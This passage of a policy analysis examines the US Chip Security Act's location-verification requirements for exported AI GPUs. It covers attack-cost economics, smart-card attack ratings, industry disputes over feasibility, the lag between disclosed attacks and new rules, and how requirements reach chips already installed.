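The cost per chip includes the chips an attack destroys as well as labour and tools. If an attack ruins one $45,000 processor in four, the smuggler loses one for every three that survive, which adds $15,000 to the cost of each surviving chip. A cheap attack that often destroys the chip could therefore cost more per working chip than an expensive one that never does.

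Commerce can only estimate these costs, and it needs a more precise estimate of the cost per chip than of the one-off cost. If the one-off cost in the example were between $500,000 and $8 million, the break-even would lie between 53 and 843 chips, which a large smuggler could easily obtain. That conclusion would change only if the cost per chip approached $10,000. An agency with a limited testing budget should therefore spend most of it on finding out how hard it is to repeat an attack on another chip.

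### How smart-card evaluators rate an attack

Makers of smart cards, such as bank cards and passport chips, have a similar problem, because the cards hold secret keys and anyone can attack them once they are issued. Accredited laboratories test smart cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and the European Union now runs its own certification scheme, EUCC, based on that standard. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the scheme's guidance on rating attacks, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), whose stated aim is to express the total effort a successful attack requires.

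The evaluator awards points under several factors and adds them up. The main ones are:

- **Time:** how long the attack takes, from hours to many months.
- **Expertise:** whether a layperson could do it or it needs specialists, perhaps in several fields.
- **Knowledge:** whether public documents are enough or the attacker needs confidential design details.
- **Access:** how many sample devices the attacker needs, and for how long.
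- **Equipment:** whether ordinary tools will do or someone has to build special ones.

A higher total means a harder attack. The totals fall into bands called basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high, which describe how capable an attacker is. A device resists a given level if every attack the laboratory finds takes more effort than an attacker at that level can supply. CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) calls for such platforms to withstand attackers of moderate or high potential, which correspond to test levels AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

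A hypothetical attack reads the signing key out of a GPU by disturbing its circuits with a laser. Specialists in several fields spend most of a year developing it, using confidential design documents, ruining a few dozen chips and building their own equipment. Developing the attack would score near the top on every factor. Once they have written down the procedure, a trained technician can repeat it on another chip in an afternoon with the same equipment, which would score far lower.

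Smart-card evaluators have traditionally scored these two phases separately, as identification and exploitation, then added the scores. The phases correspond closely to the one-off cost and the cost per chip in the break-even calculation. The laser attack might get a fairly high total because it was so hard to develop, yet a smuggler with 10,000 chips could use it at a profit. Commerce should therefore ask a laboratory for both scores as well as the total.

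Ratings become outdated as equipment gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods, so someone has to maintain them. For smart cards, much of this work falls to the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). European certification bodies set up this expert group, which has long maintained the list of attacks for laboratories to try. According to ENISA, the rating document draws on JHAS and on an industry body, the International Security Certification Initiative. Version 2, the current one, is dated 16 December 2025, and the previous version is dated 29 April 2024. Even a well-established group with a narrow subject took almost 20 months to publish a new version, though experts can exchange news of an attack in the meantime.

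A cheaper evaluation scheme exists for connected household and industrial devices. PSA Certified (2024) publishes its list of attack methods, and its laboratories examine the protected core of a chip for a fixed period, which makes the cost predictable. But the laboratories will miss any attack that takes longer than that period to find, and a smuggler can keep searching without a time limit.

### What carries over to AI chips

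The factors apply well to GPUs, since attacking one also takes time, skill, information, samples and tools. The standing expert group is worth copying too. Without one, Commerce would have to assemble a new group of experts on chip attacks for each annual review, and some of the best experts work for the chipmakers.

The points themselves do not carry over to AI chips, because experts calibrated them on smart cards, where samples are cheap and the whole device is small enough for a laboratory to know thoroughly. A few dozen ruined cards cost next to nothing, while thirty ruined GPUs at $45,000 each cost $1.35 million. But a smuggler who already owns thousands of GPUs has a supply of samples that most card thieves lack. Commerce would also have to translate scores for things like "several experts for six months" into dollars before it could judge whether an attack would be profitable.

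Product size is the harder problem. At the smart-card research conference CARDIS (2012), one speaker listed the difficulties of extending the approach to other products. Each type of technology needs its own list of current attacks, and evaluations take time and money. The speaker added that the same grade of assurance might not mean the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product, and described a retreat to a lower grade for most products other than smart cards and payment terminals. The talk is old, but a modern AI server is much larger than the products a smart-card laboratory usually handles.

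One way round this is to evaluate only the small part of the chip that guards the key. The certificate would still be meaningful, but people could easily assume it covers more than it does. In an October 2025 webinar, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2025) warned that an EUCC certificate may cover only part of a product, while the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of connected products, covers the whole product over its entire life. A certificate for an AI server's key store would not cover the GPU's firmware, the board or the machine that measures the reply time, and a smuggler can attack whichever of those is weakest.

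### The dispute over readiness

The most prominent argument about the bill has been over whether location verification can be deployed. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, the association's president, John Neuffer, said its members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine trust in American chips. The objection is stronger against the 2025 text than against the later wording, which accepts audits, because inspectors can clearly visit data centres.

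Nvidia, a member of the association, had taken a harder line in private. According to Freedom Bunker's account of a Semafor story, former congressional staffers said that in 2025 the company called the location requirement impossible. Nvidia said that meeting it would take entirely new technology and that the result would be easy to spoof.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a very different account in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), reports that Foster said they never put anything in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his description.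 Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection deserves some caution. But he is unusually well placed to follow the discussion. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he is a former particle physicist who designed several computer chips, and that the independent experts it interviewed agreed with him that the technology was readily available.

Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence than either private account. By December 2025, the company had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official explained that the feature estimated a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A year later, Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that the company had "developed and deployed" Fleet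 Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Huang did not mention Foster's account, but his claim that Nvidia has already deployed such a tool makes it hard to argue that nobody can build one.

Running a tool on more than 100,000 GPUs shows that honest customers can install it, but not how often it misses a diverted chip or what happens when the operator tries to deceive it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that the number of chips covered does not measure effectiveness against diversion. Nvidia's claim of impossibility did not prove correct, but its 2025 warning about spoofing still could.

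Cost now looks like a weaker objection. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), also drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the methods the bill accepts.

Trade associations have asked for proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it there. It cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and a statement by Nvidia that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The Center's argument is right, but a few prototypes are not enough to detect a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Commerce could start with one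 chip model in one or two countries. Around 3,000 chips would be enough to measure false alarms, and testers could move some additional chips on purpose to see whether the check detects it. If the check performed well, Commerce could extend it, and audits would cover everyone else in the meantime.

### The objection about new vulnerabilities

A mechanism that monitors a chip may also give an attacker a way into it. O'Grady's main worry is that companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries as elsewhere, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could locate the chips in sensitive government or military systems or, if the mechanism could alter the chip's operation, switch them off. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker. Buyers may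 believe the chips are dangerous even where the risk is small. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether such features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denied.

O'Grady's precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. It attached a data field to each message that allowed the government to recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let a user forge this field, so that the chip encrypted normally but the government could not read the message. The chip was never widely adopted. O'Grady wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. The Clipper chip is therefore a better warning about mechanisms that their own users can defeat than about mechanisms that let outsiders in. A smuggler could defeat a location check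 by sending Commerce false data, much as a Clipper user could forge the field.

The general worry does not depend on the Clipper chip, however, and supporters have answered it in two ways. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that the draft bill prohibits features that could degrade cybersecurity and leaves more invasive mechanisms for a later feasibility study. The published texts only partly support this. The U.S. Senate bill defers methods that modify a chip's functionality until an assessment, but it does not prohibit features that could degrade cybersecurity. It makes Commerce analyse new vulnerabilities and gives priority to confidentiality. Huizenga's amendment comes closer to a prohibition, although its wording probably means only that Commerce need not require a harmful mechanism.

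The other, technical answer is that location verification need not compromise the chip or the customer's confidential data, according to security specialists cited in TRT World's article. This is plausible for a timed reply, which gives the server no access to the customer's work. The same argument would be a poor defence of a kill switch, because an attacker would want the ability to stop a chip.

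Commerce could separate these cases by asking what an attacker could do with complete control of the mechanism. Through a program that only reads data, the attacker could learn which chips a company has and roughly where they are, which could be embarrassing and, for a military site, dangerous. An attacker who controlled firmware updates could change how the chips behave, and one who controlled a kill switch could stop a hospital's or a bank's computers. The worst case for a read-only program is tolerable in most commercial data centres, and an exporter can leave the program off servers that stay in the United States. A circuit is harder to leave out because designers normally put the same one in every chip of a model, including those that American agencies buy.

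### Three candidates

The test gives different results for a firmware improvement, a tamper-evident enclosure and a new on-chip circuit. The results below are judgements about typical examples, and a real product could do better or worse.

| Question | Firmware that extends remote attestation to older chips | Sealed enclosure around a server | On-chip circuit that guards the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
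| Does it work? | Probably; researchers have demonstrated the method on one older model | Yes, if someone checks the seal | Unknown until test chips exist |
| Can exporters deploy it? | Yes, before shipment | Yes, with arrangements for repairs | Only in a new chip design |
| Money and performance | Low | Cheap seals, expensive inspections | Design effort and chip area; probably little slowdown |
| New weaknesses | A faulty or malicious update | Few in the chip itself | A permanent flaw in every chip of the design |
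| Cost to defeat | High only if the key is hard to extract | Falls on each server | Potentially high for each chip |
| Decision | Replace the old firmware | Add at inspected sites | Wait for specified evidence |

The firmware candidate resembles a real one. Fleet Intelligence still lacks attestation on Hopper chips, and in December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia was looking for ways to support older models with its location feature. Transformer describes a successful demonstration of timed replies on the H100, a Hopper chip, using the GPU's ability to prove its identity cryptographically. Hopper may therefore need only an update or a change to Nvidia's service, rather than new circuits.

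Replacing the firmware is the right decision here because two versions cannot usefully run side by side, provided that testers confirm before release that the new version keeps every protection the old one had. Nvidia would try the update on a few thousand chips first, since a fault could disable a whole data centre. The new firmware should also block operators from reinstalling the old version, or a smuggler will go back to it. But if an attacker can read the key out of Hopper's circuits for $500 a chip, the update would do little to stop a large smuggler, and Commerce would need to keep the audits.

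The enclosure's appeal is that a smuggler must defeat it on every server, so the cost can't be spread over a large shipment. But a server often holds eight GPUs. If a forger can open the case and restore the seal for $4,000, that is only $500 a chip. Deterring every profit-seeker in the earlier example would take $12,000 a chip, or $96,000 a server.

Technicians will also have to break seals to repair servers. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server has 12,500 servers, and if 5% of them need to be opened in a year, somebody must compare 625 broken seals with the repair records. At sites that inspectors already visit, checking the seals adds a few minutes per server and the enclosure makes it harder to swap chips between visits, so adding it there is sensible. At other sites, nobody would check the seals. A seal does not show where a server is, so it can only supplement a location check.

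The on-chip circuit would be a small separate block that holds the signing key and resists attempts to read it, much as a smart card does. Unlike the other two candidates, it could make copying a key harder on every chip, but it is also the hardest to correct. Before requiring it, Commerce should wait for test chips from the intended manufacturing process, an independent laboratory's separate ratings for developing and repeating an attack, and measurements of any slowdown. A company's simulation would not be enough. Commerce could pay for some of this work so that the next review has evidence to decide on. If the results are good, the circuit should be added to the existing mechanisms and not replace them, at least until it has been shown to work in the field.

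Some proposed circuits would do much more than guard a key. O'Grady describes a January 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND for chips that can do only a limited amount of processing on each licence and need regular renewals. A smuggler could no longer profit just by hiding a chip's location, because the chip would stop being useful when its licence ran out. But a fault in the licensing system could also stop honest customers' chips, and an attacker who took over the system could stop them deliberately. Testing can reduce that risk but cannot settle whether the United States should sell chips with an off switch. To require such chips, Commerce would also have to rely on a disputed reading of the bill's clause on kill switches. Congress may have to consider the question anyway, because Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced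 GPU and make the chip verify that licence before connecting.

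## How far a yearly review trails new attacks

When researchers publish a way to defeat a required security mechanism, exporters can lawfully keep shipping chips that rely on that mechanism until the Commerce Department changes the requirement. The lag is the time from the disclosure of an attack to the date when newly exported chips must resist it. It begins with the wait for the next review, which is the only part that more frequent reviews shorten. Commerce then has to assess the attack and write a rule, and manufacturers need time to comply.

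A mechanism may also be useless for longer than the lag. A smuggler who discovers an attack has a strong incentive to keep it secret, so smuggled chips may pass a check for a year or more before anyone publishes the flaw.

### Average and maximum lag

Let *T* be the interval between reviews and *P* the time from the end of a review to the date when exporters must comply. If researchers are equally likely to publish an attack on any day, the average wait for a review is half the interval, so:

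average lag = *T* ÷ 2 + *P*

An attack that becomes public the day after a review has the longest lag, *T* + *P*.

Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce require an enhancement up to two years after it completes an assessment. If Commerce takes the full two years, requirements based on yearly reviews would trail new attacks by an average of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 years and a maximum of 3 years.

| Interval between reviews (*T*) | Time after the review (*P*) | Average lag | Maximum lag |
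|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 2.25 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 1 year |

Switching to half-yearly reviews doubles the number of reviews and shortens the average lag by three months. Cutting *P* from two years to six months shortens it by a year and a half without any extra reviews. Even with daily reviews, the lag would still be two years if Commerce took two years to act on what it found.

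The frequency of reviews matters more when *P* is short. The wait for a review makes up a fifth of the average lag when *P* is two years, and half when *P* is six months. It therefore makes sense to speed up the rule first and consider more frequent reviews afterwards.

The formula assumes that disclosures are spread evenly over time, but researchers often publish around conferences, so a December review might come soon after a busy season or just before one. The table also assumes that Commerce uses the whole period allowed. It could act within weeks, because export control rules don't need a comment period, or it could never act, because the amendment says "may".

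The lag could exceed the figures in the table for two reasons. First, Commerce needs time to study an attack before it finishes a review. If it stops accepting new evidence three months before the review ends, the average lag rises to 2.75 years and the maximum to 3.25. Second, Commerce has two years to "require" an enhancement, but the amendment does not make clear whether the rule must take effect by then or only be published. If Commerce published a rule on the last day and then gave manufacturers a year to comply, *P* would be three years and the average lag 3.5.

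### Before the first review and after the last

The lag is longer at the start, because the first review may come as late as two years after enactment. If the President signs the bill in mid-December 2026 and researchers publish an attack in January 2027, the first review might finish in December 2028 and the new requirement might take effect in December 2030, almost four years after the disclosure. The average lag is three years for attacks that become public in the first two years after enactment, and 2.7 years for those that become public in the five years from enactment to the last review.

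Commerce can often avoid the four-year wait. Its first rule is due by December 2027, so it can use that rule to address attacks published early enough, for example by relying more on audits. The wait is a danger mainly when the only good defense is a technique too new to include in the first rule.

The last review that the bill requires is due in December 2031. An attack published that November could still be considered in it and lead to a requirement by December 2033. An attack published in January 2032 would come too late for any required review, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Commerce could still respond under its other powers, but without a deadline.

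### Whether the deadlines are too long

Rehman, the blogger without legal training who criticised the bill's wording on audits, made the four-year worst case a main complaint in November 2026. Rehman wrote on the forum LessWrong that some of the bill's deadlines were "longer than my AI timelines", meaning Rehman's estimate of how soon AI will transform or endanger the world. Rehman also doubted that it was safe to wait until December 2027 for even basic mechanisms, and urged readers to press Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

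The arithmetic is right. Rehman is also right that the 2025 text was faster in one respect, because it set the assessment one year after enactment, which would have made the worst case three years. But that deadline applied to a single assessment, and the 2025 text set no deadline for Commerce to act on its annual reviews. The response to an attack published in 2029 could therefore have taken longer under the older bill.

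The seriousness of the delay depends partly on how soon AI becomes dangerous, which lawyers have no special expertise in predicting. In the shorter term, the concern is that chips change quickly. Eastland reported that Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. By the time Commerce responded to an attack on Blackwell, many exporters might be shipping a different generation, and the new requirement might not suit it.

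Manufacturers need time to test new firmware on many combinations of hardware, and a new circuit has to wait for a new chip design, which commonly takes years. If a rule required a new circuit from the day it was published, a manufacturer could not export the finished chips in its warehouse.

These are good reasons to allow two years for a circuit, but not for a change in procedure. BIS can make audits unannounced almost immediately, and a firmware update might need only a few months. Suppose four out of five enhancements involve firmware or procedures and take four months after the review, while the fifth needs a circuit, whose makers still get the full two years. The average *P* is then eight months, and yearly reviews give an average lag of 14 months.

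Huizenga's amendment would allow deadlines like these, because two years is only a maximum. It would also require the annual report to Congress to include, where applicable, a roadmap for introducing enhancements in good time. Commerce could use the roadmap to set a separate date for each kind of change.

### Three disclosures from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on confidential computing give some idea of what these delays would mean. Confidential computing uses processor features to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. Remote attestation, the signed statement about a machine's identity and software, lets the customer check that the protection is on.

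Researchers weakened those protections at least three times in the space of a year:

- **October 2025:** An attack exposed the keys that support attestation on Intel and AMD processors, but AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said such attacks remained out of scope.
- **April 2026:** Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that attackers could forge attestation reports on AMD server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD had firmware fixes ready.
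- **September 2026:** A further attack made it possible to forge attestation on Intel's technology and had a more limited effect on AMD's, but both companies said it fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

These attacks targeted the central processors that work alongside the GPUs in an AI server. SecurityWeek reported that the October 2025 attack could also be used to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs. That is serious for customers who rely on it to protect data, but it does not show that anyone can copy the signing key out of a Blackwell chip, which a smuggler would need to answer a timed location check from another country. The disclosures are better evidence of how quickly a security assurance can fail, and of how vendors respond, than of a specific weakness in location verification.

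Suppose that yearly reviews had already been running, each finishing in mid-December, and that Commerce had taken the full two years after each one.

| Disclosure | Next review | Latest date for a requirement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 | December 2027 | About 26 months |
| April 2026 | December 2026 | December 2028 | 32 months |
| September 2026 | December 2026 | December 2028 | About 27 months |

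The average lag is about 28 months, close to the formula's 30, but three cases are far too few to test the formula. The October disclosure came just seven weeks before the imagined review. If Commerce had stopped accepting evidence at the end of September, it would have had to leave the attack for the following year's review, and the lag for that attack would have grown to about 38 months.

In reality, all three disclosures came before enactment, so Commerce can take them into account in its first rule.

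### How quickly a vendor can fix a flaw

AMD fixed the April 2026 flaw much faster than the bill's calendar would have required. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers had told AMD about it in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released firmware fixes for its server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months before the flaw became public. Fixes for its embedded processors, which go into specialised equipment, took until 13 April 2026, the day before publication. If Commerce had taken the longest route in the table, its requirement would have come three years after the last server fix.

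AMD's dates cover only its own part. Server makers then have to include the fix in their updates, and data centres have to install them. A buyer can check for the fix because AMD's bulletin lists the version values that a server's attestation should show once it is installed. The buyer can reject a server whose attestation shows an older version. Commerce could write the same kind of check into a requirement for new exports. If the requirement referred to the vendor's current list of safe versions, Commerce would not have to write a new rule for every fix, but it would depend on the vendor to maintain the list honestly and keep it up to date.

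Commerce could not simply adopt the vendor's severity rating. AMD scored the April flaw 5.9 out of 10, or medium severity on the standard scale, but that scale measures technical harm to the computer. If an export control agency relies on attestation to identify chips, a forged report could defeat the purpose of the check.

The lag would also be shorter if vendors told Commerce about flaws before they became public. Each month of notice would cut the average lag after publication by a month. Eight months passed between the private report and publication. With that much notice, yearly reviews and a two-year *P*, the average lag would be 22 months instead of 30. In the April case, Commerce could have considered the flaw in December 2025 and required a response by December 2027, a year earlier than in the table.

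Huizenga's amendment does not expressly require vendors to pass on flaws that researchers report in confidence, but it lets Commerce demand "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" for its register of exported chips, which might be broad enough to cover them. However, early notice would mean that more people knew about a flaw before a fix existed, and some researchers might stop reporting flaws to vendors if they thought American intelligence agencies would hear of them first.

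### Attackers who own the machine

AMD's quick response in the April case is a poor guide to what would happen after an attack by a smuggler, who would have physical access to the server. AMD treated the April flaw as a fault because an attacker could exploit it without such access. Intel and AMD exclude many attacks that require physical access from their threat models, which describe the attackers a product is meant to resist. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives this reason for declining to fix another flaw.

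This limit is sensible for the original customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a dishonest administrator. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and would lose a great deal if customers learned that its staff were opening machines to steal data. Protection against a determined person with the machine on a workbench would add cost, and most of these customers don't need it.

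A smuggler with physical access to a machine can attack it in private and without time pressure, and may be willing to ruin a few processors. In ordinary confidential computing, the server's owner is usually a reputable company that wants the protection to work, but the owner of a diverted machine is trying to defeat it. Some blockchain networks have the same problem because they accept attestations from machines that strangers keep at home.

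The September 2026 attack shows that physical access can make a hardware attack cheap. SC Media reported that it required existing control of the server's software, brief physical access and equipment costing less than $200. For a server with eight GPUs, that is under $25 per GPU, even if the attacker buys new equipment for every server. The attack would not by itself defeat a timed location check, and skilled labour would cost more than the parts. Still, Commerce should be wary of assuming that hardware attacks must be expensive.

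The lag in the law may matter little for flaws within a vendor's threat model, because the vendor has its own reasons to fix them quickly. But the vendor may do nothing about flaws outside that model, which are also the most useful to smugglers, until Commerce requires a response, so exporters could keep shipping vulnerable chips for the whole lag.

A vendor can still help with physical attacks outside its threat model when new firmware is enough. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one such attack, for which AMD provided firmware mitigations as an extra layer of defence. It released the server versions in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. SC Media reported that no simple software patch was feasible for the September attack, because the weakness was in the hardware.

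A similar mismatch affects location. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a flaw in attested TLS, a protocol meant to assure users that they are connected to a genuine, protected server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the protocol mainly checks whether the server's software is intact, not where the server is, so the user's data could end up on a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none solved the problem. A timed check is less vulnerable because a detour to another machine would lengthen the delay.

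### What a review could do about physical attacks

Commerce could start by writing its own threat model, in which the attacker owns the server, controls its software and can take it apart. Huizenga's amendment lists "updating and clarifying relevant vulnerability and threat models" among the research activities that Commerce should support where necessary. Writing a threat model would take little work and would change how officials read the other evidence. If a vendor declared an attack out of scope in a bulletin, for instance, officials would record it as a known gap in the mechanism instead of disregarding it.

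In the review, Commerce could also ask each vendor to state, for each product, whether the signing key is meant to stay secret from someone who has the chip. If so, the vendor should have to show test results from a laboratory that was free to open the server. Otherwise, Commerce would give the product's attestation less weight and also require inspections or tamper-evident seals, but the vendor would not have to redesign the chip.

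The mismatch matters less where the operator is trustworthy. The amendment lets Commerce vary the primary requirement by region and by company according to the risk of diversion. Commerce could accept attestation and timed replies from an established cloud company with guarded buildings, where the vendor's assumptions are roughly true. It could also require unannounced visits for a new trading company in a country with a history of smuggling. This would be cheaper than demanding the same precautions everywhere, but it would fail if Commerce misjudged the operator. Smugglers have set up respectable-looking companies before.

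Commerce has less direct power over the central processors that the recent attacks targeted, because the amendment does not cover them. Commerce could probably set a condition for an AI server as a whole, such as a minimum firmware version on every processor whose attestation the check relies on, but that would not fix a weakness in a processor's circuits.

Lasting protection against physical attacks would require better hardware, and the yearly review can do little more than start that work early. The review's report to Congress must identify research that could make mechanisms more robust and incentives to promote it. If the December 2028 report identified a promising way to protect keys, designers might have it ready for a chip several years later. But the last review is due in 2031, so Commerce might have only one or two chances to assess the result.

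The amendment allows Commerce to verify an exported chip's ownership and location in any manner it considers appropriate, without waiting for a review. If someone disclosed a serious attack, Commerce could send inspectors to the customers most likely to exploit it while the department worked on a new requirement.

### What faster discovery with AI would change

AI systems already help researchers look for flaws in software, and faster discovery would put a yearly review behind on more attacks. The average number of published attacks that new exports do not yet have to resist equals the number published per year multiplied by the average lag in years. If researchers published four relevant attacks a year and the lag averaged 2.5 years, Commerce's requirements would be missing ten published attacks on average. If AI doubled the rate of discovery and the lag stayed the same, they would be missing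 twenty.

To get back to ten, Commerce would have to halve the average lag to 1.25 years. With yearly reviews, the wait for the next review accounts for half a year of that, so *P* would have to fall from two years to nine months. If discovery became four times as fast, *P* would have to fall to about six weeks. If it became more than five times as fast, yearly reviews could not keep the number at ten even if every new requirement took effect on the day a review ended.

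These figures are based on the assumption that every attack is separate and equally important, which exaggerates the problem. One firmware update may fix several flaws, and many flaws would be of no use to a smuggler. The calculation is still helpful because it shows at what point cutting *P* stops being enough.

AI's progress in finding software flaws may not predict its progress in finding hardware flaws. Firmware is software, so AI could speed up the search for its flaws in much the same way. An AI system can read code, suggest a weakness and test it thousands of times, often without a real chip. Testing a weakness in circuits usually requires a physical chip and laboratory equipment, and a failed attempt may destroy the chip. AI could help plan these experiments and interpret the measurements, but they would still require chips, instruments and laboratory time.

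In their bulletins, AMD and Intel thank academic researchers and do not mention AI, though a vendor would have little reason to list the researchers' tools. At first, AI will most likely lead to the discovery of more firmware flaws, which manufacturers can fix quickly and may find first by using the same tools. Circuit flaws found with AI would be rarer but much harder to handle, because AI cannot speed up testing and manufacturing a new chip as easily as it speeds up finding a bug.

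## What a new requirement means for chips already sold

Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce may require a new mechanism only "at the time the product is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". A chip that stays in the same data centre with the same user keeps the mechanism it had at export, even if attackers have since learned to defeat it.

An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so a Malaysian company that sold its old servers to another Malaysian company would have to make them meet the current requirement. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a GPU that goes abroad for repair and comes back might also have to comply, unless Commerce exempts repairs. Renting out the chips over the internet doesn't move them, so it may not count as a transfer. Selling the whole company that owns the servers may not count either,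 which looks like an easy way around the rule.

The primary requirement has the same limit. If Commerce's first rule takes effect in December 2027, chips exported before then won't need a mechanism under the bill until they are moved again.

### How long old chips stay in use

Suppose that every chip works for exactly five years and that exports are the same each year. One year after a new requirement takes effect, four of the five yearly batches in use predate it, so 80% of the chips in use were sold under the old rule. If exports instead double each year, the five batches have relative sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the four older batches make up 15/31 of the chips in use, or about 48%.

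If exports grow by a factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, the share still under the old rule after *n* years is:

(*g*^(*L* − *n*) − 1) ÷ (*g*^*L* − 1)

With equal exports (*g* = 1), it is simply (*L* − *n*) ÷ *L*.

| Years after the change | Share under the old rule, equal exports | Share under the old rule, exports doubling | Old chips still running, exports doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
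| 1 | 80% | 48% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column counts the chips that were in use on the day of the change and are still running. When exports double, the old chips' share shrinks quickly because so many new chips are added, but the old chips hardly disappear any faster. Four years after the change, they make up only 3% of the fleet, yet more than half of them still work. The share can make the problem look smaller than it is, because a smuggler looking for 10,000 vulnerable chips cares about how many are left.

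The first annual review is due in December 2028, a year after the latest date for the first rule. On these assumptions, the bill would by then require no mechanism on between 48% and 80% of the chips abroad, except any that had moved.

The five-year service life is an assumption. Large cloud companies have recently depreciated their servers over roughly five or six years, but accounting periods are weak evidence of how long GPUs stay in use. Diverted chips may well run longer, since their owners cannot lawfully buy the next generation. If exports are the same each year, a service life of three years would leave 67% of chips under the old rule after one year, and a life of eight years would leave 88%. If exports double each year, the same range of lifetimes would leave 43% to 50%, so the growth of exports matters more than the service life.

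When a flaw is in the circuits, vulnerable chips remain in use until the last ones exported reach the end of their service life. If new exports continue to have the flaw for two and a half years after it is disclosed, and chips stay in service for five years, the last vulnerable chip goes out of service seven and a half years after the disclosure.

### Three ways to reach an installed chip

Commerce or the chip designer could still affect installed chips by updating their firmware, imposing new audit or reporting duties, or withdrawing an approval. All three depend on the owner to some degree.

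| Method | What the owner must do | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Take the server out of service and install it | The chip keeps running the old version |
| Audit or report | Admit inspectors, or disclose where the chips are | Commerce learns of the refusal and can penalise the company |
| Withdrawal of approval | Nothing, unless the order also says to stop using or return the chips | The chip keeps working, but lawful resale and further supply become harder |

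A firmware update costs an honest owner little. If it takes a server out of service for two hours, the owner loses about $2 of computing per $45,000 GPU, assuming a five-year life. Nobody can force the update on an owner who refuses it, and Nvidia opposes kill switches that could disable the chip instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Where attestation works, it reveals a refusal, because the chip keeps reporting the old version or stops reporting.

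A chip designer can use commercial leverage on customers who already have its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. A growing company that wants next year's chips has good reason to accept that condition, but a front company that already has the chips it wanted can ignore it.

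Huizenga's amendment gives Commerce a firmer basis for audits than for requiring updates to the register. The power to verify ownership and location applies to any product that "has been exported", which plainly covers installed chips. But the power to demand information for the register applies to people involved with a product "being exported", re-exported or transferred, and a company could argue that a server delivered in 2026 is no longer being exported. Commerce could avoid this argument by collecting the information at the time of sale and making updates a condition of the sale.

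American officials have no right to enter a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, so they need the owner's consent to inspect it, and usually the host government's. Violating a rule made under the amendment counts as violating the Export Control Reform Act, which allows heavy penalties, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Refusing future licences is more practical. A company that won't let inspectors count its servers is also a better target for investigation than one chosen at random.

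Withdrawal is the weakest of the three against a diverted chip. Revoking an export licence stops future shipments but does not bring back chips that have already left. Commerce could also declare that a firmware version no longer meets the requirement, and owners could then not lawfully resell chips running that version without updating them. This would matter to a cloud company hoping to recover part of its investment, but not to a military laboratory in China that has no plans to resell.

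### How payment terminals handle the same problem

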